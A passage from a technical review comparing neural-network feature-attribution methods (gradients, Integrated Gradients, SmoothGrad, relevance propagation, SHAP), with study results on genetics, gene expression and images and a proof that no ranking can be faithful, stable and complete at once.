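| Method | SmoothGrad | Dominant recall | Recessive recall | Epistatic recall | Precision | Median RSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | No | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.916 | 0.383 |
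| Plain gradient | Yes | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.917 | 0.413 |
| Integrated Gradients | No | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.768 | 0.457 |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.849 | 0.430 |

Every method found all 100 additive variants. Reynolds and Pan also tested DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, whose results were within 0.01 of those for Integrated Gradients in every column.

Smoothing Integrated Gradients improved both recall and stability, which a strict trade-off would rule out. It increased the number of planted variants in the top 1 percent from 160 to 244 out of 400, raised precision, and reduced variability. With plain gradients, smoothing added only one planted variant and made the scores less stable.

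There does seem to be a small trade-off between the two best options. Plain gradients were more stable and more precise than smoothed Integrated Gradients, but found 234 planted variants instead of 244. Nine of the ten missing variants were recessive. At the top 5 percent, the recessive gap almost disappeared (0.47 against 0.48). Reynolds and Pan combine recall, precision and stability into one score, which is 0.66 for plain gradients and 0.64 for smoothed Integrated Gradients. This difference is small enough that a geneticist looking for recessive variants could reasonably prefer the smoothed method.

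A method can miss a planted variant because it explains the network badly or because the network never learned to use that variant, so the low epistatic recall can't be attributed to the methods alone. The comparison between methods is still fair, since they all explain the same network. A standard genetic analysis, which tests one variant at a time, found no epistatic or recessive variants at this cutoff, but it found 83 of the dominant ones, more than twice as many as unsmoothed Integrated Gradients.

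The stability figures are also limited. The median covers more than half a million variants, most of which probably matter little for height, so a stable median doesn't guarantee that the top of the ranking, where a laboratory would look for candidates, stays the same. The ten networks also never saw the planted variants, so the study measures recall on the planted variants and stability on a different set.

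The stability ranking also depends on dividing by μⱼ. According to the caption of a supplementary table, plain gradients are the most variable method, with values of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ against 0.4 to 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the others. These look like absolute spreads. If so, the caption is compatible with the ranking, because a method with larger scores can have a larger absolute spread but a smaller relative one.

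### Plain gradients fail on gene expression

Grundy (2026), in *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about plain gradients. Grundy trained a network to recognize 33 tumor types from the expression (activity) of 60,660 genes, using samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public tumor dataset. The network classified 93.1 percent of the test samples correctly.

One test checked whether the top-ranked genes overlap with published sets of genes whose activity changes after a particular intervention in cells. Gradient times input gave 54 statistically significant associations, compared with an average of 14.9 for random genes with similar expression levels. Plain gradients gave none. Gradient times input also found well-known tissue markers, such as the gene for albumin, a protein that the liver makes.

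These associations are weak evidence about the network, though. Grundy ranked genes by their average expression, which requires no network, and by attributions from an untrained network. Both rankings gave significant associations as well, so an attribution can look biologically sensible without reflecting anything the network learned.

A second test replaced the values of the ten highest-ranked genes for each tumor type and measured the drop in the classification margin, which is the correct class's lead over its rivals:

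| Ranking of the genes | Drop in margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input | 28.6 |
| Attributions from an untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average expression | 17.1 |
| Plain gradients | Less than 1 |
| Random genes with similar expression | Less than 1 |

The untrained network is the most informative control. Its ranking produced about 70 percent of the drop that gradient times input did, so only the remaining 9 logits or so are clearly due to what the network learned. If Grundy had compared gradient times input only with random genes, the whole drop would have looked like evidence of a good explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends such controls in its checklist for researchers, and advises against strong claims about a model's reasoning if the attribution method depends little on the model's parameters.

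The lists of marker genes were unstable. Their average Jaccard overlap was 0.20 between different configurations of the network and 0.23 between different random initial weights. Two lists of equal length with an overlap of 0.23 share about 37 percent of their genes. These averages don't compare the attribution methods, so we can't tell from them whether missing the important genes made plain gradients any more stable.

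### Multiplying by the input

Plain gradients did well on genetic variants and badly on gene expression, likely because they ignore the size of the input. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the input, and Integrated Gradients multiplies averaged gradients by the input's distance from a baseline.

Expression levels can differ greatly between genes. Suppose a class score is 10x₁ + 0.1x₂, and a sample has x₁ = 0.01 and x₂ = 200. The gradients are 10 and 0.1, so plain gradients rank x₁ first, but x₁ contributes only 0.1 to the score and x₂ contributes 20. Replacing x₁ with zero would barely change the score, much as replacing the genes that plain gradients selected had little effect in Grundy's test. The test also suits gradient times input particularly well, because multiplying a gradient by its input estimates the effect of setting that input to zero.

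An earlier study supports this explanation. Zhao, Shao and Asmann (2022), in *Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data*, trained networks to recognize 82 normal and cancerous tissues and cell types from 27,417 samples. In fully connected networks, nearly half of the 100 genes that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT ranked highest for liver were also among the 100 most highly expressed genes. For plain gradients, the figure was less than 10 percent. Convolutional networks didn't show the same pattern, so the effect of multiplying by the input also depends on the type of network.

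For genetic variants, multiplying by the distance from the baseline can do harm. All inputs are 0, 1 or 2, so their gradients are already comparable. Reynolds and Pan used the most common genotype as the baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives a variant a score of zero in everyone who has that genotype. Only 10 to 14 percent of people carried a planted dominant variant, so its average distance from the baseline across all people was about 0.10 to 0.15 copies. For a real variant whose rarer version has a frequency of 30 percent, the average distance is 0.6. With equal gradients, this common variant would score four to six times as high as the planted one, which could explain why Integrated Gradients missed 61 of the 100 dominant variants.

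It could also explain why smoothing helped so much. Adding noise ε to a baseline genotype moves it off the baseline, and the score of the noisy copy is then roughly ε times the gradient g. Over n copies with noise of standard deviation σ, these scores average out to something close to zero but rarely exactly zero, with a typical size of

$$\frac{\sigma |g|}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Because Reynolds and Pan took absolute values before averaging over people, these small remainders add up instead of canceling. Every variant then gets an extra score in proportion to its gradient, which moves the ranking toward that of plain gradients. Dominant recall, precision and variability all moved in that direction, which fits this account. But it can't be the whole explanation, because smoothed Integrated Gradients found more recessive variants than plain gradients did.

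If this inference is right, smoothing improved both qualities partly by correcting a poor match between the method and the data, and one shouldn't expect the same gain elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues indeed found that SmoothGrad made attributions less reproducible across networks for every method except plain gradients on fully connected networks and guided backpropagation, a gradient variant, on convolutional ones. In the height study, by contrast, plain gradients were the only method that smoothing made less stable.

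Zhao and colleagues' figures may be unreliable, because repeated explanations of the same fully connected network agreed poorly in their tests, even for plain gradients, which involve no random draw. Perhaps a random component of the network was still active when they computed the attributions, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training.

### Planted features outside biology

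Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, planted relevant columns in artificial tables. Each table had 5,000 rows and 20 columns, and only five or six of the columns determined which of three classes a row belonged to. The study proposes a new method, AGOP-IxG, which filters the gradient through patterns common in the training data before multiplying by the input. The table shows the average share of the correct features among the top five or six:

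| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.895 | 0.514 | 0.521 |
| LIME | 0.915 | 0.423 | 0.367 |
| SHAP | 0.801 | 0.515 | 0.478 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.685 | 0.441 | 0.463 |
| Gradient times input | 0.643 | 0.440 | 0.467 |

LIME found the most features when the classes depended on the columns linearly and the fewest in the other two tasks. With interactions, it was only slightly better than picking six columns at random, which would average 0.30. This makes sense because LIME fits a linear model. The number of features a method finds therefore depends on the function the network has learned, so the method has no fixed richness to compare with its stability.

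The values near 0.5 don't necessarily mean the methods missed half of the relevant features. In the two nonlinear tasks, each class score depends on only two to four columns, so a "correct" list of five or six may include columns that don't affect that class. Katakam repeated everything with four random seeds, but each seed also produced new data. The variation between seeds therefore shows how consistent each method's quality is, not whether a method selects the same features each time for the same input.

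*XAI-TRIS* (2023) tests attributions on images by planting Tetris-like shapes on noisy backgrounds and treating only the shapes' pixels as relevant. This is a problem when neighboring pixels share the same noise. Suppose one pixel is x₁ = s + d, where s is the signal and d is noise, and a background pixel is x₂ = d. A model can recover the signal exactly by computing x₁ − x₂, so it needs the background pixel even though that pixel has no connection to the class. *XAI-TRIS* counts any score for such a pixel as a false positive. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same images and notes that a model can use these pixels to remove noise. If richness means finding what the model uses, an attribution that includes x₂ is richer, even though it scores worse on this benchmark.

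Photographs have no planted features, so researchers often use the object's outline instead. But *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) argues that a network may recognize a bird partly by its background. The paper plants small geometric shapes in crowded "Where's Waldo?" pictures, where the background can't help with the classification.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) relies on outlines, but it also measures the stability and faithfulness of the same methods. The network is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. In the table, localization measures how much of the attribution falls inside the outline. The pixel-flipping score is lower when the network's output falls faster as one removes the highest-scoring pixels, up to 20 percent of the image. Max-sensitivity, defined in the previous section, is lower for more stable methods.

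| Method | Localization | Pixel flipping | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| Relevance propagation, αβ rule | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Relevance propagation, γ rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| αβ rule, modified for localization | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

AttnLRP is a version of relevance propagation for transformers. The last row shows the paper's own method, which concentrates attribution on the strongest paths through the network.

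Plain gradients, the most stable method in the height study, are the worst here in every column, and smoothing improves all three scores. Among the three standard propagation rules, however, the more stable a rule is, the less faithful it is. The αβ rule is the most stable, followed by the γ rule and then AttnLRP. Three rules on one network are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that stability and faithfulness can conflict among methods that are all much better than plain gradients.

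The modified αβ rule gives up stability for better localization. Its localization is the best in the table, but its pixel-flipping score is worse than the original rule's. *Playing the Network Backward* notes that concentrating the attribution can remove evidence that the network uses outside the object's outline. Equating localization with richness would make this result look like a trade-off between stability and richness, even though the sharper map may have lost relevant features.

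### Accurate lists have to overlap

Stability and richness can't conflict without limit. Suppose that a model uses exactly k features, and that two runs each select k features with a recall of r. Each run finds rk of the relevant features, so the two runs must have at least (2r − 1)k of them in common. For r of at least ½, this gives a minimum for the Jaccard overlap:

$$J \ge \frac{2r - 1}{3 - 2r}$$

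With a recall of 0.9, the overlap is at least 0.67, and with perfect recall it is 1. With a recall of 0.75, it can be as low as 0.33, as it was for runs 2 and 3 of method B in the worked example in the first section. With a recall of 0.5, the two lists may have nothing in common. Raising recall toward 1 at a fixed list length therefore forces the lists to become more stable.

Removing an error in the scores raises both recall and stability if the error pushes relevant features down the ranking and also varies from run to run. Smoothing appears to have done this for Integrated Gradients in the height study and for plain gradients on the vision transformer. When no such error remains, choosing between methods can mean giving up some recall for stability or some stability for recall, as with the propagation rules.

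The minimum overlap also assumes that the relevant features are the same in both runs. That is reasonable when one explains the same network twice, but not always after retraining. Grundy's overlap of 0.23 between networks with different initial weights is possible whether the networks used the same genes or different ones. If they used the same genes, and the lists were as long as the set of genes they used, the lists' recall could be at most about 0.69. If they used different genes, a method could make the lists agree only by misdescribing at least one network.

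## Why do attributions change when the input or the training run changes?

Grundy's gene lists disagreed, and it was unclear whether the method or the networks caused the disagreement. The same question arises whenever an attribution changes. The slope of a network's function may change with the input, and retraining changes the function itself.

### Curvature

Bhusal and colleagues worked out the effect of a changed input for a model with one unit, f(x) = H(w·x), where w is the vector of weights and H is a smooth activation function. Its gradient is

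$$\phi(x) = H'(w \cdot x)\, w$$

Take a nearby input x′ and write s = w·x and s′ = w·x′. Both gradients are multiples of w, so the distance between them is

$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| = |H'(s') - H'(s)| \, \|w\|$$

By the mean value theorem, H′(s′) − H′(s) equals H″(ξ)(s′ − s) for some ξ between s and s′. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |s′ − s| = |w·(x′ − x)| is at most ‖w‖ ‖x′ − x‖. Together these steps give

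$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| \le \sup_z |H''(z)| \; \|w\|^2 \; \|x' - x\|$$

H″ is the curvature of the activation function, or how quickly its slope changes. Dividing both sides by ‖x′ − x‖ shows that the local Lipschitz estimate from the section on measurement can't exceed sup|H″| ‖w‖².

Softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, shows how much the bound can vary. Its formula is log(1 + e^{βz})/β, and a larger β makes the corner sharper. The curvature peaks at β/4, so with ‖w‖ = 2 the bound is 1 for β = 1 and 100 for β = 100. For ReLU, the curvature at the corner is infinite, so the bound is infinite and gives no guarantee.

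Bhusal and colleagues also derived a bound for Integrated Gradients with baseline u:

$$\Big( \sup_z |H'(z)| \, \|w\| + \tfrac{1}{2} \sup_z |H''(z)| \, \|w\|^2 \, \|x - u\| \Big) \, \|x' - x\|$$

The first term, which doesn't involve curvature, arises because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so even a linear model's scores change with the input, as they should. The second term can greatly overestimate the change. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), it is infinite, but the actual score with baseline 0 equals x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1.

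A model with one unit can't show the most troubling kind of instability, though. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou point out in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) that a small change to the input changes all the model's scores by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same. If H always increases, two inputs with the same output also have the same s and therefore the same gradient.

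Gradient attributions can change abruptly where a function has a corner. For example, a network can compute min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which has a corner where x₁ = x₂. Its gradient is (1, 0) at the input (1, 1.01) and (0, 1) at (1.01, 1). The output is 1 at both inputs, but the top feature changes from x₁ to x₂.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, extended the curvature argument to deep networks. They consider the surface of all inputs that give the same output. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so it turns when the surface bends. For min(x₁, x₂) = 1 the surface is an L-shaped line, and the gradient turns by 90 degrees at the corner. If n(p) is the gradient at p scaled to length 1, then for a softplus network whose gradient stays away from zero

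$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}| \, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C \, d(p, p_0)$$

Here λ_max is the largest curvature of the surface near p, d is the distance along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. If the surface is strongly curved, the distance along it can be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two inputs that look alike may be far apart along the surface.

These upper bounds prove that low curvature keeps gradients stable, but not that high curvature always makes them unstable. Recent networks at least have finite curvature because, as *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU are now the norm. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the borders, so the paper analyzes a slightly blurred copy of the network instead.

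The number of features also matters. Changing every value in an input by ε moves the input a distance of ε times the square root of the number of values. That distance is about 388ε for a standard ImageNet input, which has 150,528 values, and about 55ε for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found attributions more robust for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet, though they used a different network for each.

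Ghorbani and colleagues were the first to attack attributions deliberately. They altered images imperceptibly so that the predicted class stayed the same but the maps from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT changed greatly. Integrated Gradients was the most robust of the three. Dombrowski and colleagues later made the maps of six methods resemble a target of their choice, while the network's output hardly changed. Attributions can also change without a deliberate attack. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8 brightness levels, on average less than 30 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000.

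### Shattered gradients

Depth may make gradients less stable. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, plotted the gradients of untrained ReLU networks with one input and one output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

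The explanation comes from counting paths. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from input to output, and a path counts only if every unit on it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each of two inputs activates half of the units in a layer and that a quarter of the units are active for both. Half of the units that are active for one input are then active for the other. Over L layers, the share of common paths, and with it the correlation between the two gradients, falls to

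$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

For 24 layers this is about one in 17 million. Residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, keep much more of the correlation. With normalization and suitable rescaling, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. For a 100-layer network, the theory predicts a correlation of about 0.7 if each layer's contribution is scaled by 0.1, and about 0.1 without that scaling.

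The analysis covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The assumption about shared units also fails for nearly identical inputs, which activate mostly the same units. So the formula doesn't predict how much a trained network's gradient map will change when someone adds a little noise to a photograph. It does give a reason to expect noisier gradients in deeper networks, and *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites measurements of gradient noise that increases with depth.

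### A duplicated feature

Retraining can change an attribution even if the function has no curvature at all. Suppose that a table contains the same measurement twice, so x₁ = x₂ in every row, and that the correct output is this shared value. Three linear models then fit the data perfectly:

| Model | Gradient | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
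| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |

We cannot tell which model is right from any amount of such data, because the input (0, 1) never occurs. Which model we get depends on the random seed. If we train the model ax₁ + bx₂ by gradient descent, every step changes a and b by the same amount because the two columns are identical, so a − b stays at its initial value. Training ends when a + b = 1. Starting weights of (0.3, −0.1) lead to (0.7, 0.3), and starting weights of (−0.2, 0.4) lead to (0.2, 0.8), which reverses the ranking of the two features.

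Srinivas points out in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that two models can agree at infinitely many inputs and still have very different gradients. For example, the three models above agree on the whole line x₁ = x₂, but their gradients also depend on how their outputs change as the input moves off the line.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) proves that, for perturbation methods that remove features, the difference between two models' attributions is limited by the difference between their functions. But removing x₁ by setting it to zero turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), where the functions differ, so occlusion also ranks the columns differently for each model. If the missing x₁ were instead filled in with the value that x₂ implies, the altered inputs would stay on the line, and Shapley values would split the credit equally for all three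 models. These attributions would be stable under retraining, but they would credit x₂ even for the model x₁, which ignores it.

### The same labels with arbitrary gradients

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved a much more general result. Take a classifier that assigns one of two labels according to the sign of a score h(x). Take any other function g that is continuous, bounded and piecewise differentiable. For any small distance ε, there is a second classifier, with score ĥ, that assigns the same label to every input and satisfies

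$$\nabla \hat{h}(x) = \nabla g(x)$$

at every x more than ε/2 from the decision boundary, where the label changes.

The proof builds ĥ from g by adding a constant that lifts g above zero in each region where the label is positive, and subtracting one that pushes it below zero in each region where the label is negative. Constants don't affect the gradient, so ĥ has the same gradient as g except near the boundary, where ĥ needs a steep slope to cross zero.

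For example, let the label depend only on the sign of x₁, and let g(x) = sin(5x₂). Outside a narrow strip around x₁ = 0, the new score is sin(5x₂) + 2 for positive x₁ and sin(5x₂) − 2 for negative x₁. The gradient there gives x₁ an attribution of zero, although x₁ alone determines the label. Integrated Gradients with the baseline (−1, 0) and the input (1, 0) follows a path across the strip and attributes the full score difference of 4 to x₁. If the baseline were on the same side of the strip as the input, x₁ would receive an attribution of zero.

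In this theorem, "the same predictions" means the same labels, and the scores can differ. Two networks whose scores are equal throughout a region must have the same gradients inside it. The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that ordinary training would find one.

Two networks that turn logits into probabilities with the usual softmax function can give equal probabilities for every input and still have different logit gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, note that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but adds ∇g to every logit's gradient. If g(x) = 100x₇, feature 7 can move to the top of a gradient map without any change in the predictions. Gradients of the training loss don't have this problem, because the added function cancels out.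 Yet many attribution papers, including those that introduced saliency maps, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, used logits.

To find out how much gradients differ in practice, Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of several tables. They compared the gradient maps that pairs of networks gave for the same input, and as a reference, the maps that one network gave for different inputs. The table shows the share of the top five features that two maps had in common:

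| Dataset | Different inputs, same network | Same input, new random seed | Same input, one training example changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Warfarin | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Adult | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

On the seizure data, two networks' explanations of the same case were no more alike than one network's explanations of two different cases. On the Adult income data, two networks' explanations of the same case shared about four of their top five features. The freedom that the theorem describes therefore has large effects on some datasets and modest effects on others. Some of the variation in explanations occurs where the networks' predictions also differ. On German Credit, at least two of the sampled networks disagreed about the label for 57 percent of the test cases.

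### Sampling noise and real differences between networks

Sampling alone could make KernelSHAP's scores differ between networks. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, tested this on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, or 435 feature pairs. They ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one network with different background samples, and then on 20 different networks. A pair's flip rate is the share of runs that rank its two features in the less common order, and they call a pair unstable if this rate exceeds 10 percent.

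| What varied | Unstable pairs | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Background sample of 50, one network | 47 (11%) | 0.03 |
| Background sample of 200, one network | 18 (4%) | 0.02 |
| Network, 20 trained | 380 (87%) | 0.28 |

Sampling noise therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement. The clearest case is two nearly duplicate features, the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98. Their order never changed when only the background sample varied, but it had a flip rate of 0.40 across networks. The next section covers an impossibility theorem that Caraker and colleagues prove about ranking such features.

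The 87 percent, however, combines the effect of a new random seed with that of a new split of the data into training and test sets. In a similar experiment with boosted decision trees, keeping the split fixed reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37 to 23 percent. The paper reports no such check for neural networks. The rankings also use importance averaged over many patients, which can cancel some of the sampling noise. Attributions for one person, such as Alice, the loan applicant in the first section, may be noisier.

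A cleaner design removes the other causes of disagreement in advance. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) fine-tunes 200 language models with the same settings but different random seeds. It keeps only the models whose accuracy doesn't differ significantly and the texts that all of those models classify the same way. It then explains the classifications with layer-wise relevance propagation, which involves no sampling. Any remaining disagreement between the explanations must come from differences between the models.

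### Disagreement within and between model classes

Choosing another type of model can change explanations too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared four types of tree-based model with logistic regression on 24 datasets. The study used only test cases where all five models predicted the same label, and measured the rank correlation between the SHAP scores of two models at a time, in 93,510 comparisons. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

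These comparisons include no neural networks. Those appear in a separate, three-way experiment:

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Share of pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Neural and linear | 0.509 | 46.9% |

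Two neural networks' attributions match each other only slightly better than they match those of a model from another class, probably because networks trained from different starting points learn different functions. The title's claim that the class determines the explanation therefore fits trees and linear models much better than neural networks, as Thackshanaramana partly acknowledges.

The study's main control is weak because it probably compared identical models. Thackshanaramana trained pairs of XGBoost models, a kind of boosted tree, on the same data with different seeds, found a correlation of exactly 1.000, and took this as proof that training randomness plays no role. But Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost ignores the seed unless it draws random subsets of rows or columns. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* avoids this problem by turning subsampling on and checking that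 the models differ. The gap between model classes shrank from 0.261 to 0.078 when Thackshanaramana used LIME on five of the datasets, and the main results cover only tabular data with two classes.

Some of the disagreement between model classes is still genuine. In a linear model, the SHAP score of feature j is its weight times its distance from the average, wⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), regardless of the other features. A tree can make the effect of education depend on experience, and its SHAP scores then reflect this interaction.

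### When is a change an error?

If the scores change while the network and the input stay the same, the method is at fault, as in the 11 percent of pairs that were unstable on a single network. The method is also at fault if two networks give the same output for every input but get different attributions. This can happen with relevance propagation when the networks' internal structures differ. It happens with logit gradients when the output being explained is the class probabilities and the two networks' logits differ only by a function of the input that is the same for every class.

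When the input changes, the gradient may correctly change too. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that their attacks reveal fragility in the network rather than a fault in saliency methods, since each map gives the true sensitivity at its own input. They are right, but a map may hold only for tiny changes to the input. At (1, 1.01), the gradient of min(x₁, x₂) gives x₂ a score of zero. Lowering x₂ by 0.01 has no effect, but lowering it by 0.5 reduces the output by 0.49. Someone who takes the zero to mean that x₂ is unimportant will be wrong, even though the derivative is exact.

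After retraining, one can check whether the networks really differ by changing the same features in both. Suppose the two columns in the duplicated table come from two sensors. If the first sensor fails, the model x₁ breaks down and the model x₂ is unaffected. Their different attributions are therefore useful to an engineer who has to maintain either model, but a scientist can't use them to learn which column matters more in the world, because the columns are identical in the data.

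The same test could settle the question about the gene lists, by replacing the genes on the first network's list and measuring how far the second network's classification margin falls. A large drop would mean that the second network also uses those genes and that its own list missed some of them.

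## Can one ranking be faithful, stable and complete?

If two retrained networks rank a pair of features in opposite orders, any ranking that puts one of the features first contradicts one of the networks. In May 2026, Caraker and colleagues built an impossibility theorem on this observation. It concerns only the order of the scores, not their size. Let φⱼ(f) be the score of feature j in a trained model f, and let j ≻ k mean that the ranking puts j above k. The theorem has three requirements:

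- Faithful: if φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f), then j ≻ k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model f.
- Complete: for any two features, either j ≻ k or k ≻ j, so there are no ties.

"Complete" can also mean that the scores add up to the change in output, as they do for Integrated Gradients. Using this meaning, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. (A linear method gives the sum of two models the sum of their attributions.) Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, although Caraker and colleagues describe the result as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist.

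The new theorem assumes only that, for two correlated features j and k, there are two equally good models f and g that rank them in opposite orders, with φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and φₖ(g) > φⱼ(g). Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after a film in which witnesses contradict one another. The duplicated columns in the previous section are an example, because different starting weights led to the models 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂ and 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂.

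The proof takes five steps:

1. Suppose that a ranking meets all three requirements.
2. Because it is complete, it puts one of the two features first. Say that j ≻ k.
3. Because it is stable, j ≻ k also holds for g.
4. But g gives k the higher score, so faithfulness to g requires k ≻ j.
5. No ranking can put each feature above the other, so there is no such ranking.

If the ranking puts k first, the same argument works with f in place of g.

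Completeness turns out to be unnecessary here. Faithfulness to f already requires j ≻ k, and faithfulness to g requires k ≻ j, so no stable ranking can be faithful to both models, with or without ties. Under this definition, a tie is unfaithful to both. Ties are a way out only if "faithful" means that the ranking never reverses a model's order. Caraker and colleagues switch to this weaker meaning when they measure unfaithfulness, because they count a tie as zero. The proof then does need all three requirements, and giving up any one of them is enough:

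| Ranking | Model 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂ | Model 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ | Requirement given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow each model's scores | x₁ first | x₂ first | Stable |
| Always put x₁ first | x₁ first | x₁ first, against its scores | Faithful |
| Always report a tie | Tie | Tie | Complete |

### What remains possible

Caraker and colleagues conclude that exactly two families of methods remain. Single-model rankings follow the scores of one trained model, so they are complete and faithful to that model. If training is equally likely to favor either of two features, two independently trained models rank them in opposite orders with probability 2 × ½ × ½ = ½. Averaged rankings use the mean scores of many models. They are stable but tie features that matter equally on average. A later section covers the averaging procedure, DASH, which has a companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*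 (2026).

The middle row of the table belongs to neither family. A method could average many models and then order tied features alphabetically. Its rankings would be stable and complete but would contradict half of the models. Such a ranking is of little use, but because it is possible, "no third option" holds only if one rules out arbitrary tie-breaking. Caraker and colleagues also exempt confidence intervals and set-valued answers from the claim.

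A flip rate of one half is the worst case. Suppose that two features differ in average importance by Δ, and that the difference varies between models with a standard deviation of σ. If the variation follows a bell curve, a model reverses the usual order with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50 percent for Δ = 0, 16 percent for Δ = σ and about 2 percent for Δ = 2σ. Caraker and colleagues compared the formula with the observed flips of 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It was accurate where Δ was at least half of σ. For the other 674 pairs, it predicted an average of 40 percent and the observed rate was 18 percent, so even nearly tied features often flipped much less than a coin would.

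A correlation over the whole ranking can hide these flips. For two models that favor different members of a group of m correlated features, out of P features in total, the proved upper limit on Spearman's rank correlation is

$$1 - \frac{3m^2}{P^3 - P}$$

With P = 20 and m = 5, the limit is 0.99, so two rankings could look almost identical by this measure even if they place different features first within the group.

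Averaging over M models shrinks the gap between two equally important features to a typical size of σ/√M, but the gap is almost never exactly zero, and either feature is equally likely to lead. To get exact ties, the proof assumes a balanced ensemble, in which each feature of a group leads in the same number of models. In practice, declaring a tie requires a cutoff. Caraker and colleagues declare a tie when the average gap is less than 1.96 standard errors.

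### What a tie costs

A complete ranking of m features is one of m! possible orders. If all of them are equally likely, reporting a tie removes

$$\log_2(m!)$$

bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. This is 1 bit for two features and 6.9 bits for five. A tie between five features still identifies all five, but no longer tells them apart, so some richness is lost. The theorem therefore gives a precise version of the trade-off between stability and richness: for features whose order depends on the training run, a ranking that contradicts none of the models can't distinguish them.

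The order of features from different correlated groups can stay mostly the same across models even when the order within each group changes. Caraker and colleagues ran a simulation with boosted trees and four groups of five features, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group. Features in the same group changed places in 48 percent of comparisons between models, while features in different groups did so in less than 2 percent.

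The lost bits are useless to a scientist studying the data, but an engineer maintaining one particular model, as in the two-sensor example, needs them. For debugging, Caraker and colleagues recommend showing the deployed model's own scores next to the averaged ones, with a warning that the order is unstable. Ties also don't help a laboratory that can test only three of five tied genes.

### How general is the result?

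Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theorem. The full formalization has 305 theorems and lemmas and uses 16 axioms, but the impossibility theorem needs only the Rashomon property and none of the axioms, so it applies to any kind of model and any scores with that property. Translating the work into Lean also exposed two contradictions in the original axioms. One axiom stated that every collection of models is balanced, which is false for a collection of identical models.

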